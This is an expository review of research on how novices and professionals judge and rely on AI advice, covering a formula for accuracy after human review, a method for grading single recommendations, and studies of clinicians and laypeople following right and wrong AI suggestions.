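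Levy argues that none of the five criteria can help a novice who is truly at a loss. In long-running disputes such as the one over climate change, both sides offer polished arguments, well-qualified supporters and accusations of bias, so it takes expertise to apply the criteria properly. In his view, people mostly use them to decide which new sources to trust, based on the sources they trust already. His argument is convincing where one side is trying to confuse the public, but less so for a program whose answers somebody can score. Levy himself accepts that a record of successful repairs helps people choose between mechanics.

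Someone who has chosen a system still needs to find its wrong recommendations. If the system has been right 90% of the time, they can expect about ten errors in 100 recommendations, but they can't tell from that record which ones are wrong.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to single recommendations with and without such a record. They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then gave its recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. About half had received information about the AI's accuracy.

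Both groups showed the same broad pattern. Participants hardly changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a confident one. They changed them most when it contradicted a confident one, and less when they had been unsure. This is odd, because by the usual rules of probability a person who is nearly certain should change their estimate less than one who is undecided. The pattern held whether the AI was right or wrong. It suggests that people may give way most on the judgements they felt surest about, which is unfortunate if they were sure because they had information that the system lacked.

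### When checking is easier than doing

Some advice needs no trust, because checking it is much easier than producing it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a few minutes. The checker confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed numbers are unchanged. Formal mathematical proofs are similar, since a computer can check each step.

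People can also judge a repair by its result. If a car wouldn't start this morning and starts after the mechanic has worked on it, the owner can tell that the repair worked without understanding engines. Goldman adds the condition that the treated system should recover faster than an untreated one would. Recovery from a cold within ten days of taking a remedy doesn't meet this condition, because colds usually clear up in that time without treatment.

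Levy notes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the person choosing can build on what the experts agree on. If two chatbots' answers about a tenancy dispute differ only on whether the notice period is one month or two, the tenant only has to look up that fact.

A prognosis is much harder to check. If a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, neither the patient's death nor survival shows whether the doctor was right. Only the results of many such predictions could show whether they are any good. A legal strategy has the further problem that the client never sees how the case would have gone with a different one, so a client who loses may still have had excellent advice.

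Most advice lies somewhere in between, and a novice can check parts of it. Someone who knows no law can find out whether a case cited by a chatbot exists. A nonexistent case is a good reason to reject the argument, but an argument that cites a real case may still be bad. Similarly, someone who can't program can see that an app written by a language model opens and saves a file, but not that it stores passwords without protection.

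### Advice that nobody can judge afterwards

Economists call a product or service a credence good if buyers can't assess its quality even after using it. In Levy's example, a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. By contrast, people can judge a chair by sitting on it in the shop and a restaurant meal by eating it.

Suppose a garage replaces the brake pads on 100 cars, 30 of which didn't need it. All 100 drivers leave with good brakes and may recommend the garage to their friends. A driver could ask how often other people's mechanics replace their pads, but the answers might differ because people drive differently. Levy says that settling the matter would require a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

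Much expert advice is hard to judge even after the outcome is known. The doctors who were content with their antibiotic prescriptions in the 1970s could see that a patient had recovered, but not whether the patient would have recovered on another drug, or on none. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an expert system gives good advice. Experience doesn't necessarily teach users to tell good advice from bad either, because they get the same feedback after an unnecessary treatment as after a necessary one.

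The garage also profits from the repairs it recommends. A chatbot doesn't sell repairs, so asking one instead removes that reason for bad advice, but the driver still can't tell whether its answer is right.

### How review can lower accuracy

A person who reviews a system's advice will correct some of its errors, but will also reject some advice that was right. Suppose each case has exactly one right answer. The accuracy after review is then:

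a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dw

Here a is the system's accuracy, f is the share of right advice that the user rejects, d is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects, and w is the chance that the user's replacement for wrong advice is right. Rejecting right advice always causes an error, because any other answer is wrong, but rejecting wrong advice helps only if the user then finds the right answer.

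These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. The expert rejects 3% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while the novice rejects 10% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. After rejecting wrong advice, the expert finds the right replacement 80% of the time and the novice 30% of the time.

| Reviewer | System's accuracy | Right advice rejected, per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
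|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 27 | 48 | 92.1% |
| Novice | 90% | 90 | 6 | 81.6% |
| Expert | 99% | about 30 | about 5 | 96.5% |

With the system that is right 90% of the time, the expert's review improves decisions, but the novice's makes them considerably worse. The novice can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, accepting 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. The novice's review still does harm because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, and because the novice seldom knows what to do instead.

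With the 99% system, even the expert makes the results worse. The expert is as skilled as before, but the 1,000 recommendations now include only ten errors to find and 990 correct ones that the expert could mistakenly overrule.

Review raises accuracy only if the system's accuracy is below dw/(dw + f). This limit is about 94% for this expert and 37.5% for the novice, so the novice's review helps only if the system is usually wrong. To improve on the system that is 99% accurate, the expert would have to reject fewer than about one in 200 right recommendations while still catching 60% of the wrong ones.

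The doctor in the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model rejected a recommendation only after working out the best treatment, so the doctor could do no harm and f was zero in the formula. Real reviewers also act on hunches and half-remembered rules, and they will reject some advice that is right.

Real reviewers may also overrule a better system less often, which lowers f but probably lowers d too. People who knew their own values of f, d and w could keep review from making things worse by no longer overruling the system once doing so did more harm than good. But they can learn those values only by finding out which recommendations were right, and with a credence good they don't find out. Researchers have measured how often professionals accept wrong advice, but individual users rarely have such figures about themselves.

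Asking for a second opinion has a similar limit to overruling the system, although it seems safer. Suppose the novice sends a specialist every recommendation from the 90% system that they doubt. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the specialist receives 90 that are right and 20 that are wrong. The system was therefore right in about 82% of these cases, and the specialist has to be right more often than that to improve the results.

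### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights all errors equally. With the 99% system, the expert spoils about six right recommendations for every error corrected. That may still be worthwhile if the spoiled recommendations give patients a slightly weaker drug, while the corrected errors would have killed someone. Review reduces total harm when the errors it corrects would have been, on average, more than about six times as harmful as the errors it introduces. A hospital could sensibly have a person check for fatal doses and let the program choose between two similar painkillers.

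Users may also know facts that the system lacks. Suppose half of the ten errors in 1,000 cases arise because a patient's allergy is missing from the records. If patients rejected a drug only because of a known allergy, and then asked for the next best one, they could prevent about five errors while rejecting almost no right advice. The expert in the example corrects about as many errors but spoils 30 right recommendations. Novices therefore do best when they reject advice because of something they know, such as an allergy or that a citation does not exist, rather than because the advice sounds wrong.

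Some choices have no right answer until the user sets a goal. One treatment may give a patient a longer life on average, while another leaves the patient well enough to keep working. A system can estimate both effects, but its recommendation of one over the other can't be accurate or inaccurate until somebody decides which matters more. Hardwig argues for deferring to experts only on questions that evidence bears on, so his argument gives the patient no reason to leave this decision to the cardiologist, though the patient still relies on the cardiologist's figures to make it.

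### Grading a single recommendation

A general track record doesn't show which recommendations are bad, so a user would like some evidence about the particular one they receive. Language models can output confidence estimates, but researchers can test whether that confidence is justified only on questions with known answers. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a method for questions where no correct answer is available, which is to vary the question and see whether the model's recommendation changes.

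They want to measure epistemic warrant, their term for the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. It has four grades. Suppose the model is asked whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and it recommends a laptop.

| Test | Example | Grade if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same words again | No Warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | "A tablet or a laptop?" | No Warrant |
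| Make it more specific | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| Make it broader, or move to a related case | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes every test gets Strong Warrant. The user can also use the grade to decide what to find out next. A student given a Conditional recommendation needs to find out which kinds of student it doesn't suit. If the recommendation gets No Warrant, the model has given no steady preference for the student to rely on.

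Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven language models with 100 everyday questions, each with two possible answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, received a grade of No Warrant on 81 questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol received it on 25. The grades sometimes differed sharply from the models' stated confidence. For example, two models gave their confidence as 100% on whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, but both answered inconsistently when the researchers repeated the question.

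To test the grades, the researchers first compared them with the opinions of about 20 people per question. People agreed with each other more on questions where the model's recommendation received a higher grade, and the link was statistically significant for six of the seven models. But agreement among laypeople is a poor measure of correctness. When asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, people split 14 to 8, judging by the published score, although coal is clearly worse on most measures.

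A smaller test gives better evidence. It used 40 questions that subject experts had written or reviewed, with the expected grades fixed in advance. On the 30 questions for which the experts had named a better option, every recommendation that received a grade above No Warrant matched the experts' choice. The exact grades were less reliable. The best model matched the expected grade 60% of the time and the worst matched it 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

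The main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Without RULE145, which excludes clindamycin for patients with meningitis, MYCIN would still have listed clindamycin first for *Bacteroides* every time, even after someone made the question more specific by adding that the patient had meningitis. The recommendation would have received a higher grade than with the rule, because the program would not have changed its advice when it should have.

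Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. They suggest that organisations first test a model on a wide range of questions to see whether it gets nearly the same grade on all of them. That would expose a model that never revises its answers, but probably not one with a single gap like the missing rule.

A low grade is therefore more informative than a high one. It gives even a novice a reason to hesitate, whereas a high grade can reflect either knowledge or a gap in it. Grading one recommendation took about 30 extra queries, which is easy for software but tedious for a person typing them into a chatbot. Vardi and Sedoc haven't tested whether people who see the grades make better decisions. They note that this will be hard to measure, because the grades are most useful where nobody knows the correct answer.

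## How do professionals respond when the system is wrong?

Researchers measure how people respond to wrong advice by using cases whose answers are already known, such as videos of tissue that a pathologist has since examined. They show doctors or nurses these cases with recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and compare the decisions that follow right and wrong advice. The better experiments also record what people decide without advice. Often the researchers write the advice themselves and tell participants that an AI produced it, which lets the researchers choose which cases come with wrong advice.

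In some experiments, participants answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer. Researchers then know which decisions the advice changed, but people may be reluctant to drop an answer they have just given. In other experiments, participants see the advice from the start. This is closer to how many real systems work, but researchers can't tell from a wrong answer whether the participant followed bad advice or misread the case.

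Few of these experiments involve professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and only two of them recruited specialists in the subject or people who already used AI. Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine.

### What an overall accuracy figure hides

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists, with about 15 years of experience on average, to judge 24 skin lesions from images. They first rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong.

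With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%. This could mean that they ignored the advice, or that it helped and harmed them almost equally. Sorting all 5,352 decisions by who was right at the start shows some of both:

| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
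| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists followed the AI's advice in correcting 139 wrong answers, but also in changing 82 right answers to wrong ones. They made nine other changes against the advice, and the net gain from all the changes was 54 correct answers. The biggest loss, shown in the second row, was the 1,245 answers that stayed wrong although the AI had given the right one. If the dermatologists had adopted every recommendation, they would have been right 79% of the time.

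Two measures separate these failures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, which happened in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), so underreliance was severe. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a correct answer keep it when the advice is wrong, which happened in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The two measures need to be read together, because a user who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a user who always ignores it scores the reverse.

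Counting how often people agree with the system is even less useful. In more than half of the decisions, the dermatologist and the AI were both right from the start, so there was no error for the advice to correct.

The dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI adopted more of its correct advice, but they also kept fewer of their own correct answers when it was wrong. According to Raees and Papangelis, appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Greater trust made these dermatologists more willing to change their minds but did not make them better at judging when they should.

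### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Overreliance was much more visible in an earlier experiment on chest X-rays. For *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

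Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, and another 28% were right in both. The other doctors did worse, with 42% wrong in both cases and 17% right in both. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes alone. In two of the cases, the abnormality was in an area that readers are known to overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, and accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the advice was right. Wrong advice may do the most harm where a doctor's own technique is weakest, since a doctor who rarely checks behind the heart has no reason to start when the advice suggests a problem elsewhere.

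Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Sánchez (2026) describes the design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

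| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested the system only on cases it got right might have concluded that inexperienced radiologists could now read mammograms as well as very experienced ones. The difference between these two groups appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced group misclassified more than half of the images.

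These figures show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a specialist who has just seen ten correct ones. They don't predict how often AI will mislead radiologists in a clinic, because the AI here was simulated and made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do.

A system can also be wrong by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The chest X-ray experiment had no unaided readings, so this study is better evidence that the AI caused the extra misses. However, it had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. The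 readers may have searched less carefully where the AI had marked nothing.

### Flawed advice from language models and newer tools

Doctors might do better if they knew how AI goes wrong. Qazi and colleagues' preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes a randomised trial conducted from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

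Doctors offered unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores appear to average all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors did not have to look at the recommendations or accept them.

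The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to make doctors immune to bad advice. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse. There was also no group without AI, so the 14 points measure how much better doctors did with good advice than with partly bad advice, not whether those given partly bad advice would have done better with none.

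*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, directly compares trainees with qualified clinicians, but on very little data. It tests a program that highlights sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten who hadn't each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, with the program's help for two of the four children.

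When the program was right, trainees made the right decision in 11 of 16 cases and qualified clinicians in 9 of 16. When it was wrong, trainees were right in 0 of 4 cases and qualified clinicians in 4 of 6. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction, but the larger difference, when the program was wrong, is based on only ten decisions. If training made no difference, all four of those right answers would still come from the qualified clinicians about 7% of the time.

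In this study, the researchers accidentally left in a sentence from one child's notes that said he had autism. The program suggested that he didn't, and only two of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who worked without it. The numbers are again tiny, but the highlighting evidently didn't make people notice the most important sentence in the file. Participants were also slightly more confident when the program was wrong than when it was right, so their confidence would not have helped identify its mistakes.

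*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) studied 68 participants, 59 nurses and 9 doctors. Each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost points.

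Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680), counting cases in which they ran out of time as rejections. Yet before they learned the answer, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in right ones. On average, they sensed some difference between good and bad advice but often accepted the bad advice anyway. These averages don't show whether any one person accepted a recommendation they doubted. Some participants may have spotted the errors and rejected the advice while others noticed nothing.

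The participants' judgement was still useful because the AI was so poor. They were right to accept or reject its advice 66% of the time, whereas accepting all of it would have been right 48% of the time. With a sufficiently accurate system, the same rejection rates would lower accuracy. By the earlier formula for accuracy after review, people who reject 16% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice can improve on a system only if it is right less than about 75% of the time, even if they always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

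The study's participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified that they were nurses or doctors. Nurses also don't normally make independent diagnoses, so many of them were probably judging advice they couldn't have produced themselves. That makes the study less informative about specialists, but hospitals might most want to use such a system in a similar situation.

### Experts who reject right advice

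Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and the cancer is hard to see at an early stage. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, assessed 96 videos with and without a real AI system. The researchers classified 1,034 decisions by comparing each endoscopist's unaided answer with the AI-assisted one.

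The AI was right in 85% of these decisions. The endoscopists were right in 69% without it and 74% with it. In 16% of all decisions, they gave a wrong answer although the AI had given the right one. In nearly all of these, they had been wrong at first and stayed wrong.

The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists more, raising their accuracy from 68% to 75%, while the experts' rose from 71% to 74%. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason and said that it "did not feel right".

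Cases of initial disagreement are the most informative, because they are the ones in which the advice could change something. The counts from this study and the dermatology study give these rates:

| Group | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Dropped a right first answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |
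| Less experienced endoscopists (Roser and colleagues) | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Expert endoscopists (Roser and colleagues) | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

In no group is the figure in the first column much higher than in the second, as it would be if people could tell good advice from bad. The four expert endoscopists changed their minds equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, although 18 cases are too few to say much about experts in general.

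The dermatologists look worse than that, but the scoring probably explains part of it. Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who started with the right answer could be marked wrong after becoming only a little less sure. Correcting a wrong answer usually took a much larger change in the rating. On average, the dermatologists moved their ratings about a tenth of the way towards the AI's, and only very slightly further when the AI was right.

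These specialists judged the same kind of images as the AI, with no patient to examine or question, so they had no extra facts, such as a patient's allergy, to justify overruling it. More likely, they overestimated their own accuracy. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but nobody had told them that they were about 64% accurate on these images. A specialist who does better in a clinic, with the patient present, might well have guessed a higher figure and seen little reason to defer.

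After their review, they had a wrong answer in 30% of the cases where the AI was right and a right answer in 44% of the cases where it was wrong. By the formula, review at those rates improves on a system only if the system is less than about 60% accurate, and this one was much more accurate than that.

Underreliance may also explain a well-known result about language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through difficult written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they may also have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never received its best answers. As Sánchez points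 out, the trial didn't measure which happened, so it is weaker evidence of underreliance than the endoscopy study, which recorded what the AI showed for every case.

### What expertise protects against

Experience can make people better at spotting bad advice, or it can just make them harder to persuade. Either way, they follow wrong advice less often. Studies can distinguish the two effects by checking whether experienced people also follow correct advice less often, as they would if they were just harder to persuade.

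The mammogram experiment suggests that experience improves judgement. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and were no less accurate when the suggestions were right. In the dermatology study, more experienced doctors resisted more of the wrong advice but also adopted less of the right advice, which looks more like stubbornness than better judgement. The AI's net effect on accuracy was about the same for dermatologists with up to five years of experience as for those with more.

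The difference may come from how the studies presented the advice. The radiologists saw each suggestion alongside the image and had seen the system get ten cases in a row right. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had an answer of their own to defend. If so, the same specialist could trust one system too readily and dismiss another, depending on when the advice appears.

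Expertise also seems to protect people only where they can work out at least part of the answer themselves. Radiologists in the chest X-ray study did better overall than the other doctors, but still tended to miss abnormalities in places radiologists commonly overlook. Users can't catch a system's mistakes in blind spots they share with it. Experience also doesn't help much if the user stops looking, as the breast-screening readers may have done when the AI marked nothing.

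A hospital can't easily tell in advance which doctors will follow wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues recorded participants' years of experience and other characteristics, but none of these significantly predicted which doctors within each group would follow it. Some doctors with fairly high overall accuracy followed wrong advice both times they received it. A hospital that wants to know how its staff respond to wrong advice therefore has to test them with it.

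### From test cases to the clinic

Advice is wrong far more often in experiments than in practice. Planted errors made up a fifth of the advice in the dermatology study, a quarter in the chest X-ray study and half in the study of nurses. Overall accuracy depends heavily on this rate. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. At that rate, inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time and very experienced ones about 71%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded as they did in the experiment, the figures would be about 77% and 80%.

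People would probably respond differently at work than in the experiments. Participants who keep seeing errors have reason to stay alert, especially if they lose points for missing them. A doctor whose system has been right for months has less reason to, and so may be more likely to miss a rare error. The experiments can't show how much more likely, because they last an hour or two and each participant sees only a handful of errors.

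Written cases and online images differ from clinical work in other ways. A doctor in a clinic can question the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and has a strong motive to get the answer right. The doctor may also be tired and have a full waiting room. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI made suggestions during live consultations with simulated patients. It notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis still comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks.

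There is some evidence from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. According to the article, clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. That quarter is well below the rates in the mammogram experiment, but clinicians still accepted wrong readings even though the stakes were high and they could presumably check the tracing itself.

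Care can also improve overall even if professionals rely too much on the system in some cases. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two people read each image. AI support raised cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that readers had missed, were no more common with AI support. Some readers may still have overlooked cancers because the AI did, as in the eye-tracking study, but the AI helped readers find more cancers than it may have caused them to miss.

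That trial could detect a benefit because it had a comparison group and followed the women afterwards. Most hospitals have neither when they install a system. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses had been responding to those alerts one patient at a time, and they could not tell from any single case how often the model was wrong.

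## What happens when untrained people rely on AI for advice or work?

Suppose a man suddenly gets the worst headache of his life, and his neck feels stiff. These are classic signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain, and he needs emergency care. If he asks a chatbot what to do, three things can go wrong. He may mention only a bad headache because he doesn't know that its sudden start is important. He may describe everything and get the right advice, but miss it among several harmless explanations or think it exaggerated. Or the chatbot may tell him to lie down in a dark room, and he may follow that advice.

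Only his lying down in the dark room is overreliance. A warning not to trust chatbots might prevent that, but it would also make him more likely to dismiss good advice, and it wouldn't help him describe the headache. The experiments on skin lesions, X-rays and mammograms could not show what happens when information is missing, because the doctor and the AI judged the same image. An untrained person has to decide what to tell the AI before it can give advice, and that decision requires some of the knowledge they lack.

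### Chatbots and medical self-assessment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors helped write ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, with conditions ranging from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and each scenario included irrelevant details. Participants read up to two scenarios. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as right if at least one appeared on a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

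Three groups of participants each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

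The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the level of care. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing the level of care, which usually matters more to a patient than naming the illness.

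Even someone who followed every one of the models' recommendations would have chosen the wrong level of care in more than 40% of cases. Participants in all four groups also tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the right answers disappeared.

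| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Given the whole scenario, the models would have named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases, but a relevant condition came up in only about 69 of every 100 conversations. In at least 34 of those 69, the participant left it out of the final answer.

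Missing information explains part of the fall from 95 to 69. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported an hour of severe stomach pains but didn't say enough about where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. With those details, it would probably have suggested gallstones.

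Not all of this was the users' fault. Doctors interview their patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot could ask the same questions. The models also made mistakes that missing details don't explain. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model focused mainly on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

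Participants lost even more correct answers by leaving out conditions the model had correctly suggested. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants had very little ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant cleverly thought to hold back a symptom and see whether it fitted the conditions the model suggested. Another relied on how confident the AI seemed.

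The same figures show that about 61% of the conditions in the final answers were wrong. Some of these must have come from the chatbot, but participants may have thought of others themselves. Participants gave no answer before the conversation, so the trial can't show how often bad advice replaced a correct idea. The trial is therefore much better evidence that users miss good advice than that they rely on bad advice.

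Tests without human participants would not have revealed these problems. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. A model playing a patient is given the whole scenario and probably describes the symptoms more fully than most people would.

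### When the system has all the facts

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the problem of missing information by entering the symptoms for the participants. In March 2024, they gave each of 600 laypeople in Germany one of 27 case descriptions that real patients had written. Participants decided whether the case needed emergency treatment, an ordinary doctor's appointment or only self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and decided again.

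Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Of the 170 participants who were wrong at first and received correct advice, 63 (37%) switched to the right answer. Of the 29 who were right at first and received wrong advice, 8 (28%) gave up their right answer. These rates are almost the same as those of the less experienced endoscopists. Medical training apparently doesn't guarantee better use of advice, although the two studies involved very different tasks.

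Ada helped participants in the study by Kopka and colleagues because it gave correct advice to far more of the people who needed it than it misled. Even so, 107 people ignored correct advice that would have fixed their mistake, while only eight gave up a right answer because of wrong advice. Making participants more suspicious of Ada could have prevented at most eight errors and would probably have caused more.

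Participants' accuracy was almost the same before (54.8%) and after (54.2%) reading ChatGPT's advice, because two effects roughly cancelled out. They recognised more of the emergencies afterwards (90.9%, up from 68.2%) but correctly chose self-care about half as often (8.1%, down from 16.3%). Based on the percentages, only about 22 participants appear to have had an emergency to judge, and the improvement in recognising emergencies wasn't statistically significant.

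Interviews with another 24 people suggest why ChatGPT made some users more cautious. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, but became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Others who couldn't reconcile the advice with what they already believed said they would see a doctor quickly. They chose the visit to avoid a decision that the extra information had made harder, not because they had accepted or rejected the advice.

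### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models by late 2026 standards. Greater medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already succeeded in about 95% of cases when they had the facts. To help users more on that task, a newer model would have to get more information out of them and make the important advice harder to miss. The old models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so better answers could help users directly with that choice.

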